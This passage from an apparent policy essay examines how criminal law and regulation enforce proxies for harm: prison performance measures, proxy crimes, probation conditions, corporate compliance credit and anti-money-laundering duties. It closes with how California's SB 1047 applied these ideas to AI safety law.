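| Conditions | Avoid undue suffering | Floor space, noise, food |
| Management | Run the prison efficiently | Staff turnover, training |

The confinement model is less harsh than it may sound. Logan writes that courts send people to prison *as* punishment and not *for* punishment, so staff should not add to the suffering that confinement already involves. Prisons would still offer education and work, because idleness is bad for people and leads to trouble. A reading class would no longer have to reduce reoffending to be worthwhile, as it did under the old ideal, and an evaluator would only need to know whether prisoners can attend it and find it useful.

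A backward-looking purpose makes process measures sufficient. If a prison aims to carry out a deserved sentence decently, class hours are part of the achievement itself, whereas if it aims to reform people, they are only a proxy, and a poor one if the classes change nobody. The crime and the sentence are already in the past, and an evaluator can observe the confinement directly, so she does not have to predict anything or estimate what the prisoner would have done if he had gone somewhere else. Logan changed the goal to one that evaluators could observe, rather than finding a better proxy for public safety.

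He wrote that whether imprisonment reduces crime may be a valid and important question, but that it has no bearing on how well a particular prison performs. The confinement model also assumes the sentence is appropriate. It leaves legislators and judges to decide whether a burglary deserves one year or four, which is as hard to measure as whether a burglar has reformed.

### The model in three prisons

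Logan had already tried out the model in *Well Kept* (1992), which compared three women's prisons: a new private prison in New Mexico, the state-run prison that had held New Mexico's women prisoners until June 1989, and a federal prison in West Virginia. He drew 333 indicators from official records and surveys of staff and inmates, but had only 131 of them for the federal prison and no survey of its inmates. He compared the prisons in pairs on each indicator and marked each result as better, worse or about the same. A prison's score was its wins plus half its ties, divided by its total comparisons. The private prison won 187 comparisons, lost 75 and tied 202, so it scored (187 + 101) / 464, or 0.62. The state prison scored 0.44 and the federal prison 0.40.

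The private prison did much better than the state prison on the staff surveys, but the state prison did better on the inmate surveys in every dimension except activity. When asked to compare security directly, staff said it was somewhat better at the private prison, and inmates said it was somewhat better at the state one. Logan found that the private prison ran a stricter regime, which the staff liked and the inmates resented. He treated the official records, which favoured the private prison, as decisive. But whether strictness makes a prison better depends partly on what the prison is for, so the choice and scoring of the indicators still relied on a view of the prison's purpose.

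Logan's index gave the same weight to how often a prison tested inmates for drugs as to the share of tests that were positive. In one month, the private prison carried out 18 tests on suspicion for every 100 inmates and the federal prison carried out 6. Logan counted frequent testing as good security procedure, so the private prison scored better on that indicator. But 31% of its tests were positive for opiates, compared with 10% at the federal prison, which scored better on that measure. The share of positive tests is much better evidence of which prison had less drug use, though it also depends on whom the staff chose to test.

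The study also could not establish that private management caused the differences, because the prisons differed in age and design and Logan observed them at different times. He acknowledged in his 1993 essay that nobody had tested the full set of indicators for validity or reliability. He did not want anyone to take a single indicator very seriously, but he hoped that the errors in many indicators would partly cancel out.

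### Keeping crime rates in view

The political scientist John DiIulio, who directed the project for which Logan wrote, took a milder position. In *Rethinking the Criminal Justice System* (1992), he agreed that police officers and prison staff have only limited influence over crime, and that judging them on crime and reoffending alone hides much of what they do. He proposed four purposes for the whole system: doing justice, promoting secure communities, restoring victims, and promoting alternatives to crime. But he insisted that crime and reoffending rates were still important measures that officials should keep using and refining.

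DiIulio's reason was that the justice system's influence on crime is small but not zero. He cited a National Academy of Sciences panel that thought rising imprisonment might have reduced crime by 10% to 20%. He also quoted James Q. Wilson, who said that if the effect were zero, society could abolish arrests and prisons without suffering for it. Wilson thought the useful question was which feasible change would reduce crime most, and answering it requires measuring crime.

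In his essays for a collection with colleagues, DiIulio compared the arrangement he had in mind to McDonald's. The company knew that a restaurant's profits depended partly on the local economy, so its inspectors also checked things a manager could fairly be held responsible for, such as whether the floors were clean and the salt shakers full. The company still measured profits, and would presumably have dropped the salt shaker check if it had proved unrelated to them.

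DiIulio also criticised Logan for mixing measures of process with measures of performance. He thought that four of the six components of Logan's security dimension, such as staffing and security procedures, described what the prison did, and that only drug use and significant incidents described what it achieved. He left open whether separating them would be worthwhile. The example of drug testing suggests that it would be, because an evaluator who separates them can check whether more testing goes with less drug use.

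In *New Penology* (1992), the legal scholars Malcolm Feeley and Jonathan Simon feared that the link to outcomes was already disappearing. They described a system whose objectives had moved away from both punishment and rehabilitation, towards managing groups of offenders at low cost. Officials spoke less about an individual's guilt or reform and more about statistical risk, and they expected less success in returning people to ordinary life. A system that promises only to manage offenders can treat a released prisoner's return to prison as a sign that its controls are working, even though the same return would be a failure for a system that promised to reform him.

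In the foreword to the volume by DiIulio and colleagues, Lawrence Greenfeld, then acting director of the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics, wanted to show that the justice system was more effective than people believed. He pointed out that legislators had tried to make prison sentences more likely and that such sentences had become more likely. He also noted that, after a decade of the "War on Drugs", drug offences made up a larger share of convictions and imprisonment than ever before. Without considering whether fewer people were using drugs, he concluded that the public's agenda had "produced the results that were being sought".

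Feeley and Simon's account also complicates the idea that desert replaced rehabilitation. Risk prediction concerns what people may do in the future, and a system designed to hold dangerous people at low cost has little reason to consider what they deserve. Logan's indicators would suit such a system nearly as well as they suit his own theory, since both require a prison that is secure and orderly.

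### Did missing evidence cause the change?

Researchers had measured rehabilitation hundreds of times and believed that it had failed. But nobody could measure how much a given prison contributed to its former inmates' behaviour, which programme would work for which person, or when a prisoner was ready for release, so the system turned to something it could measure.

Martinson's 1974 review, which made rehabilitation appear to have failed, came too late to have started the change. Cullen writes that faith in rehabilitation was collapsing well before then, along with faith in government generally. The share of Americans who trusted the government to do what was right most of the time fell from 73% in 1958 to under 40% by the mid-1970s. People on the left had come to believe that judges and parole boards used their discretion to discriminate against poor and black defendants, while people on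 the right believed that they used it to release dangerous criminals early. Both therefore supported fixed sentences, although the left hoped for short ones and the right for long ones. The New Zealand Department of Corrections' *Historical Background* gives a similar order of events, in which rising crime and crowded prisons produced disillusion and Martinson's review amplified it. *Reflections on Criminal Justice Reform* (Lattimore 2022) attributes the punitive policies that followed to the rise in violent crime from the late 1960s.

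Policymakers' reaction to new evidence is a better test of their motives than the timing of the change. If they had abandoned rehabilitation because the studies were negative, Martinson's correction in 1979 should have made them reconsider, and it did not. They also didn't hold the alternatives to the same standard. States introduced boot camps, intensive supervision and long mandatory sentences without first requiring comparable evidence that these reduced reoffending. Cullen is a committed advocate of rehabilitation who took part in these disputes, so his history may be biased toward his own side. But the difference in standards is hard to explain if evidence was the main cause. Many people already wanted the change, and the lack of proof seems to have served mostly as a respectable reason for it.

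The reformers who wanted milder punishment lost control of the result. Once legislators set sentences in advance, they could raise them whenever crime was in the news, and prosecutors could use the certainty of a long sentence to obtain guilty pleas. The principle that offenders should get the punishment they deserve set no fixed limit on these increases. It requires a robber to receive more than a shoplifter, but a scale from one month to five years and a scale from one year to fifty both meet that requirement.

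Prison practice changed less than the rhetoric did. Greenfeld's foreword reports that the share of state prisoners in drug, alcohol or personal counselling programmes rose from 14% to 30% between 1984 and 1990, when "nothing works" was supposedly the orthodox view. These figures don't measure the quality of the counselling, and the growing number of drug offenders may explain some of the rise. Cullen adds that programmes survived partly through inertia and partly because they kept prisoners occupied, a reason close to Logan's own justification for them. Public support for rehabilitation also persisted. In a 2001 survey, 88% of Americans agreed that it was important to try to rehabilitate adult offenders, and a 2017 survey found almost the same share.

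### What later research found about rehabilitation

From the 1980s onwards, researchers used meta-analysis to average the size of effects across many studies, instead of counting how many studies found an effect. According to Cullen, the meta-analyses consistently showed that programmes of all kinds, taken together, reduced reoffending by about 10%, an effect size of 0.10. Researchers in this field often express such an effect as a correlation. If half of the people studied reoffend, a correlation of 0.10 means 45% of the treated group reoffend, compared with 55% of the untreated group.

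A tally of separate studies can easily miss an effect of that size. Suppose each study compares 100 treated people with 100 untreated people, and the true rates are 45% and 55%. By the usual standard of statistical significance, about 71% of such studies would find no significant effect, even though the programme worked. A study would need nearly 400 people in each group to detect the difference 80% of the time. A researcher could therefore read inconsistent results correctly and still leave readers with a false conclusion, though this does not prove that Martinson's studies were too small.

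Results also varied widely around this average. Therapeutic programmes did best, especially cognitive-behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change the habits of thought that lead them into trouble. Canadian psychologists based a set of principles on these findings: programmes should concentrate on people at high risk of reoffending, address causes that can change (such as an offender's friends and attitudes), and use methods known to affect those causes. Punitive programmes such as boot camps had little effect or increased reoffending. The psychologist James McGuire, who reviewed 100 meta-analyses and systematic reviews, found that punishment and deterrence were the only approaches that repeatedly produced negative average effects.

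Randomised trials, which are better at ruling out other explanations, give less certain evidence. In a 2021 article for *The Lancet Psychiatry*, Beaudry and colleagues pooled 29 trials of psychological treatment in prison, with 9,443 participants. Treatment reduced the odds of reoffending by 28%, enough to lower a 50% reoffending rate to about 42%. When they excluded the smaller trials, the reduction shrank to 13% and was no longer statistically significant. Small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished, so the lower figure may be nearer the truth. The general claim that "nothing works" was false, but the typical benefit is modest, and for treatment inside prisons it is still uncertain.

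### How far the comparison with AI holds

Logan's argument for replacing a distant outcome with duties that an inspector can observe does not extend to AI safety law. His approach worked best on its own terms of any in this history, and AI regulators would like to copy it. But process measures were sufficient for a prison because its purpose, as he defined it, was to carry out a punishment that someone already deserved. AI safety law exists to prevent catastrophes that have not happened. A developer that lies to a regulator may deserve a fine, and a court can justly impose it without knowing whether the lie made a catastrophe more likely. But the legislature required honest reports to prevent catastrophes, and a truthful, punctual report is still only a proxy for preventing them.

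Logan's point about fairness applies better to AI regulation. A regulator's staff can't control whether a laboratory abroad trains a dangerous model, any more than a warden can control the job market that released prisoners face. It is therefore reasonable to judge the staff on the quality of their reviews, but someone else has to keep checking whether the law is making anyone safer.

The largest difference from AI safety is that reoffending can be counted. Released prisoners number in the hundreds of thousands, many offend again within a few years, and the police and courts keep records. Those records allowed Palmer to challenge Martinson within a year, Martinson to correct himself within five, and later researchers to estimate an effect that single studies had missed. If legislators misjudge whether safety frameworks work, counting catastrophes will not reveal the mistake in time. DiIulio's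 compromise was to hold officials accountable for their own work while someone kept recording the outcome. For AI, only a weaker version is possible, in which someone records incidents and near misses instead of the outcome itself.

The misreading of Martinson also shows why null results need careful interpretation. If an evaluation finds no effect from an AI safety rule, the rule may be useless, or the study may have been unable to detect a benefit. With 200 people and a common outcome, a researcher can calculate which explanation is more plausible. Catastrophes are rare, so researchers should expect a null result whether the rule is good or bad.

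## How does criminal law enforce conduct that stands in for harm?

When legislators want to stop a wrong that the police cannot catch in time or prosecutors cannot prove, they often penalize related conduct that is easier to see. Courts punish a driver for the alcohol in her blood, send a probationer to prison for missing appointments, and reduce a company's fine because it trained its staff. Regulators fine banks for failing to report their customers. People can break most of these rules without harming anyone, so the rules have to be fair as well as effective.

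### Offences that are easy to prove

In New York, anyone who drives with a blood-alcohol concentration of 0.08% or more commits a crime. The prosecutor needs a chemical test but does not have to show that the driver swerved or was unfit to drive. Lee (2021), in *Mala Prohibita and Proportionality*, explains that this limit corresponds only loosely to danger, since some people can drive a short, familiar route at 0.08% as safely as society expects of anyone. Drivers also cannot observe their own level. In a study Lee cites, more than a third of participants over the limit said they felt no buzz or only a slight one.

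The limit still appears to save lives. Shults and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2001 and found that when American states lowered their limit from 0.10% to 0.08%, deaths in alcohol-related crashes fell by a median of 7%. Utah lowered its limit to 0.05% at the end of 2018. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found that Utah's fatal crash rate was 19.8% lower in 2019 than in 2016, while the rate in the rest of the country fell 5.6%. One state over three years is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the earlier findings.

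Drink-driving is risky on average, so a legislature has a reason to discourage it whatever else the driver does. Bystranowski and Mungan (2022), in *Proxy Crimes*, reserve the term "proxy crime" for conduct that a legislature has no such reason to discourage, and which it bans only to reduce harm from some other activity. They describe three common forms:

- The conduct comes before the wrong and makes it easier, as when someone carries burglars' tools.
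- The conduct comes after the wrong and helps the offender profit from it or hide it. For example, a traveller may carry more than $10,000 in cash across the US border without declaring it.
- The offence is the original wrong without the element that is hard to prove. Bribery requires a deal, in which an official does something in return for a payment. An official who accepts an illegal gratuity commits a crime even if prosecutors cannot prove a deal.

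Such laws can reduce crime in three ways. Prosecutors can convict people whose main offence they could not prove. The police can arrest a burglar before he enters a house. The laws also make crime less attractive to an offender who obeys them, because he has to commit it without his best tools or leave the proceeds where they are.

The risk to innocent people depends on how ordinary the banned conduct is. In *Benton v. United States* (1956), police found a sledgehammer, an axe, two wrecking bars, a hacksaw and some rope in a man's car boot. He was convicted under a law that banned people from possessing tools that "reasonably may be employed" in any crime, unless they could account for the tools. An appeal court reversed the conviction because such tools have many lawful uses.

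When a proxy is much easier to pursue than the wrong it stands in for, enforcement can catch people who did not commit that wrong. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, and splitting up transactions to avoid a report is an offence called structuring. A drug dealer with $50,000 might make six smaller deposits, but so might a shopkeeper who dislikes paperwork. Internal Revenue Service agents could find such patterns in bank records and seize the money without proving where it came from. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the owners had obtained the money legally in about nine out of ten sampled cases. In 2019 Congress limited these seizures to money that came from an illegal source or whose owner was hiding another crime.

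### Is it just to punish someone who did no harm?

Bystranowski and Mungan set out the legal philosopher Michael Moore's objection to proxy crimes, such as carrying burglars' tools. If carrying the tools makes it practically certain that a person is a burglar, the prosecutor can use them as evidence of burglary and needs no separate offence. If it does not, the separate offence lets the state punish a suspected burglar without proving burglary beyond reasonable doubt. Moore also rejects prevention as a justification, because he thinks a legislature may not punish people for innocent acts to stop later guilty ones.

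The strength of this objection depends on the purpose of punishment. Bystranowski (2017), in *Retributivism, Consequentialism, and the Risk of Punishing the Innocent*, observes that people who justify punishment as deserved have strong reason to insist on a high standard of proof, while people who justify it by its consequences may want to relax the standard in some cases.

Alexander and Ferzan (2018), in *Is There a Case for Proxy Crimes?*, oppose proxy crimes as part of a theory that would replace the many offences in a criminal code with a single crime, roughly unjustifiably risking harm to others. One objection is that such a crime would be too vague, and that people need definite rules such as speed limits. Alexander and Ferzan reply that vagueness has other remedies. They also think proxy crimes create a problem over mistakes of law, because people can work out by reflection that endangering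 others is wrong, but not that the reporting threshold for cash is $10,000.

Lee gives the most developed defence of punishing the harmless offender, though it is limited. He splits total culpability into two parts, *C*ₜ = *C*ₐ + *C*_d, where *C*ₐ is the blame for the act itself, such as driving dangerously, and *C*_d is the blame for knowingly disobeying a legal directive. A driver who knowingly speeds is to blame on both counts if he knows he is endangering people. If he reasonably believes he is driving safely, his *C*ₐ is close to zero, and any punishment he deserves is almost entirely for disobedience.

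Lee then explains why disobedience can be wrong when the act is not wrong in itself. He starts from John Rawls's argument that everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions. The state needs citizens to cooperate with the rules it uses to keep people safe, settle disputes and coordinate behaviour. But Lee doubts that anyone has a duty to obey every law on every occasion, so he asks whether each rule serves the common good without imposing an unreasonable burden. Lee (2026), describing his book *Criminalizing Disobedience*, gives the example of killing a grizzly bear. Most people cannot judge for themselves which species need protection, so killing one is wrong mainly because it undermines a shared programme for protecting endangered species. He adds that the argument weakens when the state is not "cooperation-worthy".

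This defence implies that penalties should be lighter for a harmless offender than for a dangerous one who broke the same rule. It also does not cover people who break a rule unknowingly, since disobeying a directive requires knowing about it. In 1994 the US Supreme Court held in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that prosecutors had to prove a defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within months. A shopkeeper who splits his deposits to avoid the report can therefore be guilty of structuring even if he doesn't know it is a crime, although on Lee's account he has not disobeyed anything.

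The argument from disobedience fits companies better than individuals. An AI developer with a legal department knows about its reporting deadlines, and a fine does not stigmatize it the way a criminal record stigmatizes a person. Under Lee's test, though, a fine for deliberately missing a deadline is justified only if the reports serve a useful purpose.

### When a proxy crime is worth its cost

Bystranowski and Mungan approach the same laws as economists. Suppose a proxy crime carries a penalty *s*. Their model implies that the law is worthwhile if

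γ[*H*(0) − (1 − *p*)*H*(*s*)] > (1 − γ)*B*(*s*) + (σ*s* + *k*)[γ*c*(*s*) + (1 − γ)*b*(*s*)].

The left side is the harm avoided, where γ is the share of people who are potential offenders, *H* is the average harm each of them attempts, and *p* is the chance that the new law lets the police stop a crime before it happens. The right side is the cost. *B* is the value of the innocent activity that each law-abiding person gives up, σ*s* + *k* is the cost of punishing one person, *c* is the share of offenders who are punished, and *b* is the share of innocent people who are punished.

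An example with invented numbers shows how much the law's net effect depends on γ. Suppose each potential offender attempts 100 units of harm without the law and 80 with it, and the police stop a tenth of those 80, leaving 72. The law also causes each innocent person to lose 1 unit, each punishment causes a loss of 20, and courts punish 20% of offenders and 1% of innocent people. If a tenth of the population are potential offenders, the law avoids 2.8 units of harm per head and causes a loss of about 1.5. If only a fiftieth are, it avoids 0.56 and causes a loss of about 1.26, so it does more harm than good even though it is enforced equally well, because there are fewer potential offenders to deter or stop.

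The model assumes that the harm from each crime is known, but nobody can estimate that harm for AI. It does show the advantage of a rule that is easy to follow. Bystranowski and Mungan note that an honest traveller loses very little by filling in a cash declaration, so the rule can be worthwhile even if few travellers are criminals. The penalty for breaking it can still be excessive. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man had failed to declare $357,144 that he was lawfully taking abroad to repay a debt, and the Supreme Court held that the government could not keep all of it.

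They also propose letting defendants avoid conviction by proving that they did not commit the real wrong. An official charged with accepting a gift could show that he gave nothing in return. The person likely to have the evidence would then have to produce it, and legislators could decide how strong it must be. The proposal would reduce the injustice to harmless offenders, though an innocent official may find it hard to prove that a private conversation did not happen.

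### Probation and parole

A person on probation serves a sentence in the community, usually instead of going to prison, while a person on parole has left prison before the end of a sentence. About 3.7 million American adults, roughly one in 70, are on probation or parole. Courts and parole boards impose conditions on them, such as keeping appointments, passing drug tests, paying fees and staying within the county. A breach that is not itself a new crime is called a technical violation, and it can send someone to prison.

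Probation and parole conditions resemble proxy crimes, but with even weaker safeguards. The authorities want to prevent reoffending, which they cannot observe in advance, so they enforce habits they associate with staying out of trouble. A revocation hearing has no jury, and the state usually has to prove the breach only on the balance of probabilities.

The Council of State Governments Justice Center, a nonprofit that advises states, found that in 2017 about 45% of admissions to state prisons were for violations of probation or parole. Technical violations, such as missing an appointment or failing a drug test, accounted for about a quarter of all admissions. In 2023 they still led to more than 100,000 admissions. These figures overstate how many people go to prison merely for missing appointments. When the police suspect a probationer of a new crime, a prosecutor may prefer to get the probation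 revoked for a failed drug test, which is easier to prove, and the records list only the drug test.

In *Who Gets a Second Chance?* (2021), the economist Evan Rose tested how well technical violations of probation identify future offenders. North Carolina largely stopped imprisoning people for these violations in 2011, so he could observe what rule-breakers did when they stayed free. About 40% of those the reform spared from prison went on to commit crimes. Technical violations therefore picked out riskier people, but most of those caught by the old rule would not have reoffended in the period he studied. The rules also disproportionately caught low-risk black probationers. The reform closed a 33% gap between black and white probationers' imprisonment rates without much increasing the gap in their reoffending.

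### The HOPE experiments

Conditions may also work badly because officials enforce them erratically. Under ordinary probation in Honolulu, an officer might overlook many failed drug tests and then ask a judge to impose a long prison sentence. In 2004 Judge Steven Alm started Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE). He warned probationers in open court that every violation would have a consequence, had them tested at random, and sent those who failed to jail almost immediately, usually for a few days.

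Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman evaluated the programme in 2009 by randomly assigning 493 probationers to HOPE or to ordinary probation. They found large differences after a year:

| | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments | 9% | 23% |
| Failed drug tests | 13% | 46% |
| Probationers arrested for a new crime | 21% | 47% |
| Probationers whose probation a judge revoked | 7% | 15% |

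*Replicating HOPE*, from the National Institute of Corrections, notes that participants were also sentenced to less prison time when their probation was revoked. The proxies Alm enforced were keeping appointments and passing drug tests, so improvement in them mainly showed that people respond when punishment is certain. The fall in arrests mattered more because it suggested that enforcing the proxies had reduced crime.

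The federal government then paid for a larger test in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. In *Outcome findings from the HOPE demonstration field experiment*, Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned more than 1,500 probationers to HOPE or to probation as usual. HOPE did not significantly reduce arrests overall, and the only clear exception was a fall in drug-related arrests at one site. Judges revoked probation sooner under HOPE at two sites and later at one. Lattimore and colleagues concluded, in a passage reprinted by the Hawaii Free Press, that HOPE "seems unlikely to offer better outcomes and lower costs" for most moderate-to-high-risk probationers. *Project HOPE* (2016), the introduction to a journal issue on the programme, reports that a separate randomised experiment in Delaware also found no advantage over ordinary probation.

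Poor implementation does not easily explain the difference. *The implementation of the honest opportunity probation with enforcement demonstration field experiment* (2020) describes the results as "null or even iatrogenic", meaning that the programme may have done harm, even though the sites followed the model closely. It found a clash with the existing organisational culture at only one site. The experiment was also large enough to detect an effect like Hawaii's, which was 26 percentage points. With about 750 people in each group and nearly half of those on ordinary probation arrested, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of seven points.

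A more plausible explanation is that ordinary probation in Honolulu was unusually lax, which left HOPE more to improve. Alm may also have mattered, since other judges could copy his procedure but not his standing with probationers. The evidence does not settle this. The Marron Institute's *Experimental Findings on HOPE Probation* credits Hawaii's programme with "impressive success" but calls the four-site results "not especially favorable".

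American courts had already set up at least 160 programmes like HOPE by the time these results appeared. The first evaluation was a randomised trial that found a large effect on the right outcome, which is much better evidence than legislators usually have for a process duty on AI developers. Even so, it did not predict the results elsewhere. Reliable enforcement makes people comply with a condition, but it reduces crime only if the condition affects their offending, and that may vary from place to place.

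### Companies that can show they tried

Under US federal law, a company is generally liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and partly for its benefit, even if its managers forbade them. In a 1994 article, the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen pointed out that this rule can backfire, because a company that investigates its staff will find more crimes, and each discovery may expose it to prosecution. Unless a court reduces the penalty for companies that investigate, investigating may cost a company more than not doing so.

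The US Sentencing Commission, which wrote the grid for individual offenders, introduced such a reduction in its 1991 guidelines for organisations. A court first sets a base fine, usually from the seriousness of the offence, the company's gain or the victims' loss. It then works out a culpability score, which starts at 5 and rises if, for example, senior managers took part or the company obstructed the investigation. An effective compliance programme takes off 3 points. The score determines the range of multipliers for the base fine:

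| Company with a base fine of $10 million | Score | Range of fines |
|---|---|---|
| No credit for compliance or cooperation | 5 | $10m to $20m |
| Effective compliance programme | 2 | $4m to $8m |
| Effective programme, prompt self-reporting, cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | 0 or below | $0.5m to $2m |

To qualify, a company must set standards, put senior people in charge, train its staff, monitor and audit their conduct, give them a way to report wrongdoing, discipline offenders and correct whatever went wrong. Under the guidelines, failing to prevent the offence does not by itself show that the programme was ineffective. Otherwise no company could qualify, because every company being sentenced has failed to prevent at least one offence. The court penalises the company for the offence and considers the quality of its programme when setting the size of the penalty.

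Courts have almost never awarded this credit. In its thirty-year review, the Commission counted 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992, of which 11 received it. About 90% of those sentenced had no compliance programme. These numbers do not prove that programmes fail, because companies with good ones may commit fewer crimes or avoid sentencing. Federal prosecutors consider the same factors when they decide whether to charge a company, and they often settle with large ones. In practice, prosecutors therefore decide most of the reward, under guidance that has them assess whether a programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works.

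The last of these questions is the hardest, since prosecutors rarely know how many crimes a programme prevented. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that courts and regulators were rewarding policies and training that companies could adopt mainly for show. A programme that looks convincing after something goes wrong benefits the company and may cost less than one that finds wrongdoing. But withdrawing the credit would bring back the problem Arlen identified.

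### Failure to prevent

Large companies used to be very hard to convict under British law because prosecutors generally had to prove that someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind" was personally guilty, and such people are seldom close to the crime. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a commercial organisation commits an offence if a person associated with it, such as an employee or agent, pays a bribe to win it business, even if no senior person was involved. The company has a defence if it can prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery.

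Parliament has extended the model twice. The Criminal Finances Act 2017 made it an offence for an organisation to fail to prevent its staff or agents from helping others to evade tax, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 added a similar offence for fraud. That offence came into force in September 2025 and applies only to large organisations.

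These offences closely resemble the arrangement that Bystranowski and Mungan recommend. The prosecutor does not have to prove what senior managers knew, which is hard to prove. The company has to produce the evidence about its own procedures, since it holds that evidence. These offences also answer much of Moore's objection, because the prosecutor must still prove that somebody paid a bribe, and the company is held liable for its own lack of care.

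A jury considered the defence in the 2018 case of Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 employees. Its managing director had paid bribes to win contracts. New management discovered the bribes and reported the firm to the police. The firm argued that a company so small and local needed no elaborate policy, and that its contracts and general rules on honesty were enough. The jury convicted it. By then the firm was dormant and had no assets, so the judge imposed no punishment.

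Supporters can reasonably say that the prospect of conviction has led many companies to assess their risks and train their staff. Its effect on bribery itself is much harder to establish, because both parties to a bribe want to hide it. A rise in convictions could mean more bribery or better detection. The defence also leaves companies unsure how much they must do to qualify for it. Jurors assess the procedures knowing that they failed, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was.

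A failure-to-prevent offence penalises a careless company only if somebody commits the underlying crime. A firm with no anti-bribery procedures does not break section 7 if its agents happen to be honest. This is tolerable for bribery because one undetected failure is seldom a disaster and other firms can learn from later prosecutions. If legislators copied the model for AI catastrophes, they would have to attach the offence to a lesser event, such as a serious security breach. Otherwise, the court would examine the developer's procedures only after the catastrophe.

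### Banks and dirty money

Anti-money-laundering law imposes duties before anything has gone wrong. Money laundering means disguising the origin of criminal proceeds so that the owner can spend them safely. Banks must identify their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities. They must also maintain a compliance programme, with a responsible officer, staff training and independent testing. Regulators can fine a bank for weak controls without proving that any criminal exploited them.

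In 2024 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined Starling Bank £29 million. Starling had agreed not to open accounts for high-risk customers while it improved its controls, but then opened more than 54,000 such accounts. Its system had also been checking customers against only part of the official sanctions list. The regulator did not need to estimate how much criminal money had passed through the bank.

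TD Bank's American business pleaded guilty in the same year and agreed to pay about $3 billion. It had left 92% of its transaction volume, worth $18.3 trillion, outside its automated monitoring for more than six years. Three laundering networks had moved over $670 million through its accounts. The authorities could therefore connect weak controls with laundering, but that sum does not measure how much a better system would have stopped.

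Nobody knows how much money laundering the whole system stops. The best-known global estimate comes from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, which calculated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, or 2.7% of the world's economic output. It estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of that money, and probably about 0.2%. Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported in 2016 that EU authorities provisionally seized about 2.2% of estimated criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1%.

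Ronald Pol, a policy researcher, concluded in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that banks' compliance costs are more than a hundred times the amount recovered. He called the policy possibly the world's least effective policy experiment.

All these figures have serious weaknesses. Criminals do not report their income, so the total is estimated from uncertain figures for drug sales, fraud and other crimes, some of them little better than informed guesses. The compliance costs come largely from industry surveys. More importantly, the amount of money confiscated is a poor measure of how much laundering the rules prevent. If the rules deterred half of all laundering and the police seized 0.2% of the rest, the seizure rate would be 0.2%, the same as if the rules deterred nobody and the police seized 0.2% of everything. The low rate shows that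 authorities rarely confiscate criminals' money, but not how much harder the rules make that money to use.

In a 2018 article, Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday were pessimistic that anyone could evaluate the anti-money-laundering system without better data. Governments had not established a baseline or agreed on what success would look like. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets the standards, tries to assess effectiveness separately from the laws that countries have passed. It reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many were still struggling to act effectively. The 76% figure measures compliance, and could rise without any change in laundering.

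The penalties also affect what banks report. A bank can be fined heavily for missing a suspicious transaction, while reporting an innocent one costs it very little. The economist Előd Takáts showed in a 2011 model that if fines for missed reports are too high, banks report so much that investigators can no longer tell which cases matter. American institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, surveyed 19 banks in 2018 and found that a median of 4% of their reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The true figure may be higher, because banks want lighter duties and investigators can use a report without telling the bank.

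Proxy rules also harm people who have done nothing wrong. A bank can avoid the risk of a fine by closing the accounts of money-transfer firms, charities working in war zones and customers from poor countries. The bank's compliance record improves, but some of the payments move to channels that are harder for investigators to monitor.

The best argument for keeping the system is that its reports may help detectives, and this is easier to check than its effect on total laundering. In a survey that the US Government Accountability Office published in 2020, nearly three-quarters of the personnel questioned at six federal law enforcement agencies said they had used the reports in their investigations. An agency could record which reports investigators opened, which led to a charge, and which contained information they did not already have. These records would show whether the reports that banks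 are fined for not filing are useful to investigators, though not how much laundering the system prevents.

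## What do AI safety laws enforce in place of safe outcomes?

Most AI safety laws enforce documentation and procedures, much like the money-laundering rules for banks. A public authority can fine a developer for a missing document or a neglected procedure without showing that anyone came to harm. California and New York first passed bills that prohibited unreasonable risk and only later settled on this approach, so comparing the earlier bills with the later laws shows what the legislatures gave up.

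### California: from reasonable care to a published framework

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the most expensive AI models. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to "take reasonable care" to keep its models from "posing unreasonable risks of causing or materially enabling critical harms". It also barred the developer from releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" of such a harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

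The bill added process duties to these prohibitions. Before training a model, a developer had to be able to shut it down completely and had to write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The developer also had to hire an independent auditor every year. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement assessing the risk that the protocol, the company's own proxy for safety, would fail to prevent a critical harm even if followed.

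Under SB 1047, courts deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have had to consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. These considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could have found that a developer followed its protocol exactly and still took too little care.

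The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. But these penalties applied only if the violation caused injury, death, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer took too little care but caused no such harm or threat, the attorney general's main remedy was a court order.

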